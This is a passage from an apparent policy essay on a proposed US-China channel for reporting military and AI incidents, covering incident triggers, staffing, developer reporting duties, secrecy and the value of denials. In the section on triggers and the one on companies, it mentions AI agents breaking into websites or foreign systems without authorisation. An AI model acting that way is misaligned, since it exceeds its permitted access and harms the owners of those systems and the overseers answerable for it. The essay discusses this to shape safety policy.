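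Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries about cyber defences that respond automatically to suspicious activity, because the other side may mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone has examined it. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The third option is valuable because a government often cannot honestly say more in the first hour.

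Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China might find it easier to assign the work because its Foreign Ministry's arms control department already has AI among its formal responsibilities. In Washington, the subject is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Yet the Foreign Ministry does not seem to lead the new dialogue. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and who would attend, the ministry's spokeswoman referred him to the Chinese authorities in charge of it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

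### Triggers, officials and companies

For an incident channel to work, both sides need to agree on what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which events would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson divides incidents into two categories, with accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research in one and deliberate attacks that use AI in the other.

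Only Chan's description clearly covers the patrol drone's shot at the cutter. No agent broke into a website, the drone was on operations rather than in a laboratory, and nobody meant to attack. A list written with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in mind could therefore leave out the accidents most likely to involve two navies. The 1971 agreement avoided this problem by covering incidents that might lead to a nuclear detonation and risk war, including "unexplained" ones. An equivalent for AI could cover any unexplained use of force in which software chose or proposed the target.

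The threshold also affects how seriously people take each message. If the two countries reported every break-in by an AI agent, duty officers might receive several alerts a day and stop reading them carefully. If they reported only deaths, they would have no practice handling reports when the first death occurred. One solution is to report small incidents in a monthly list and keep the urgent line for incidents that might look like an attack.

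Someone must answer messages about an incident, and Triolo expects each government to need technical staff to do this, in an existing AI safety institute or a new regulator. Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders. The risk reduction centres of 1987 are a good model because their staff handle routine notifications all day and know their counterparts' formats before a crisis begins. Chinese staff would also need permission to receive and answer messages without waiting for the leadership. Even a standard reply promising an answer at a fixed time would be better than no reply.

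Companies hold much of the information about AI accidents. An AI developer may notice that its agents have broken into a foreign system days before any official does, so Triolo thinks both countries first need domestic rules that require large developers to report serious incidents. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also wants mandatory reporting and says the two governments should agree on what an AI accident is and which ones to report. A company that supplies software for a naval drone may also be the first to learn of a fault. If it finds the fault on Monday and tells the navy on Friday, the government cannot warn the rival until Friday, even with a good hotline.

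Abiri argues that the two countries should discuss prevention next, including what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices has a similar aim. Comparing these practices may be easier than agreeing on incidents, because each government can describe its tests without admitting a failure.

### Secrets and bad faith

The most useful evidence, such as a complete log, is often the most secret. Triolo says that whether an incident channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Instead of sharing the log, the owner could stop all 20 of its drones and tell the rival where to watch them return to port. This would be weaker evidence than the log but stronger than a denial alone, and it would reveal nothing about the software. If a government would do this after 80 percent of accidents and 40 percent of attacks, a rival that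 had thought an accident 50 percent likely would raise its estimate to 67 percent.

A rival may also use the channel to lie. In the extreme case, a government issues denials after 95 percent of its attacks and 95 percent of its accidents, so a denial gives the recipient no information. A recipient that put the chance of an attack at 50 percent before the denial should keep it there. Lying can thus make the channel useless, but not harmful if the recipient knows that the denials are uninformative. The greater danger is that an attacker could claim to be investigating a fault and move more boats during the hour that the recipient waits. The recipient can guard against this by looking for evidence whenever it receives a message, without lowering its defences.

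Neither government is likely to trust the other much. When Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in an interview, he also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said American laboratories must keep their lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. But the Soviet Union and the United States reached such agreements in 1963 and 1972 despite distrusting each other. A hotline is most useful between states that suspect each other, because friendly states would assume that a stray shot was a mistake.

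### Safer encounters and more of them

American officials have described a Chinese view that rules for safe encounters are like seat belts for speeding drivers. China objects to American surveillance flights near its coast, so it has little wish to make them less dangerous. From this standpoint, the risk of an accident is useful because it might persuade the Americans to stay away. That may help explain why China has suspended talks when relations were bad, which is when the talks would reduce the risk most.

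The Cold War record gives this objection limited support. American and Soviet ships kept shadowing each other after 1972, and the agreement was meant to make this safer. If the estimate that incidents fell from over 100 to about 40 is even roughly right, any extra boldness did not cancel the benefit. However, the two navies were already meeting constantly, so the agreement could not have increased their encounters much.

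Helping a rival make a new weapon more reliable can cause more accidents if the rival then uses it much more. Suppose a rival's admirals distrust their drone and send it out only 50 times a year. If advice made it ten times as reliable and they then sent it out more than 500 times a year, the total number of misfires would rise. States should therefore be more willing to share advice about systems their rivals already use heavily than about ones those rivals have yet to deploy widely. Rules of conduct, such as which way to turn when vessels meet, carry less of this risk because they do not make the weapon more attractive to use.

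### A channel without Russia

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and the September agreement covers one of them. Russia is the most important state outside the agreement. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, appears to use drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine, and resisted binding rules at the Geneva conference. Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin after their talks in Shenzhen, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, but no public account shows that they extended the understanding on military AI to Russia.

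The United States and Russia still have the 1963 hotline and the 1972 agreement, and they could apply the agreement's rules to uncrewed vessels without negotiating a new treaty. For example, programmers could prevent a drone from aiming its gun at Russian ships unless it was about to fire. Russia probably would not agree to discuss its own drones during the war in Ukraine.

A channel between two countries can still help when a third causes the incident. If someone in Russia used AI to attack an American power station and made the attack look Chinese, Beijing could deny responsibility within minutes, but Washington would have little reason to believe the denial alone. China might also have records showing that the traffic had only passed through its networks, and a working channel would let it send them to Washington before the United States responded.
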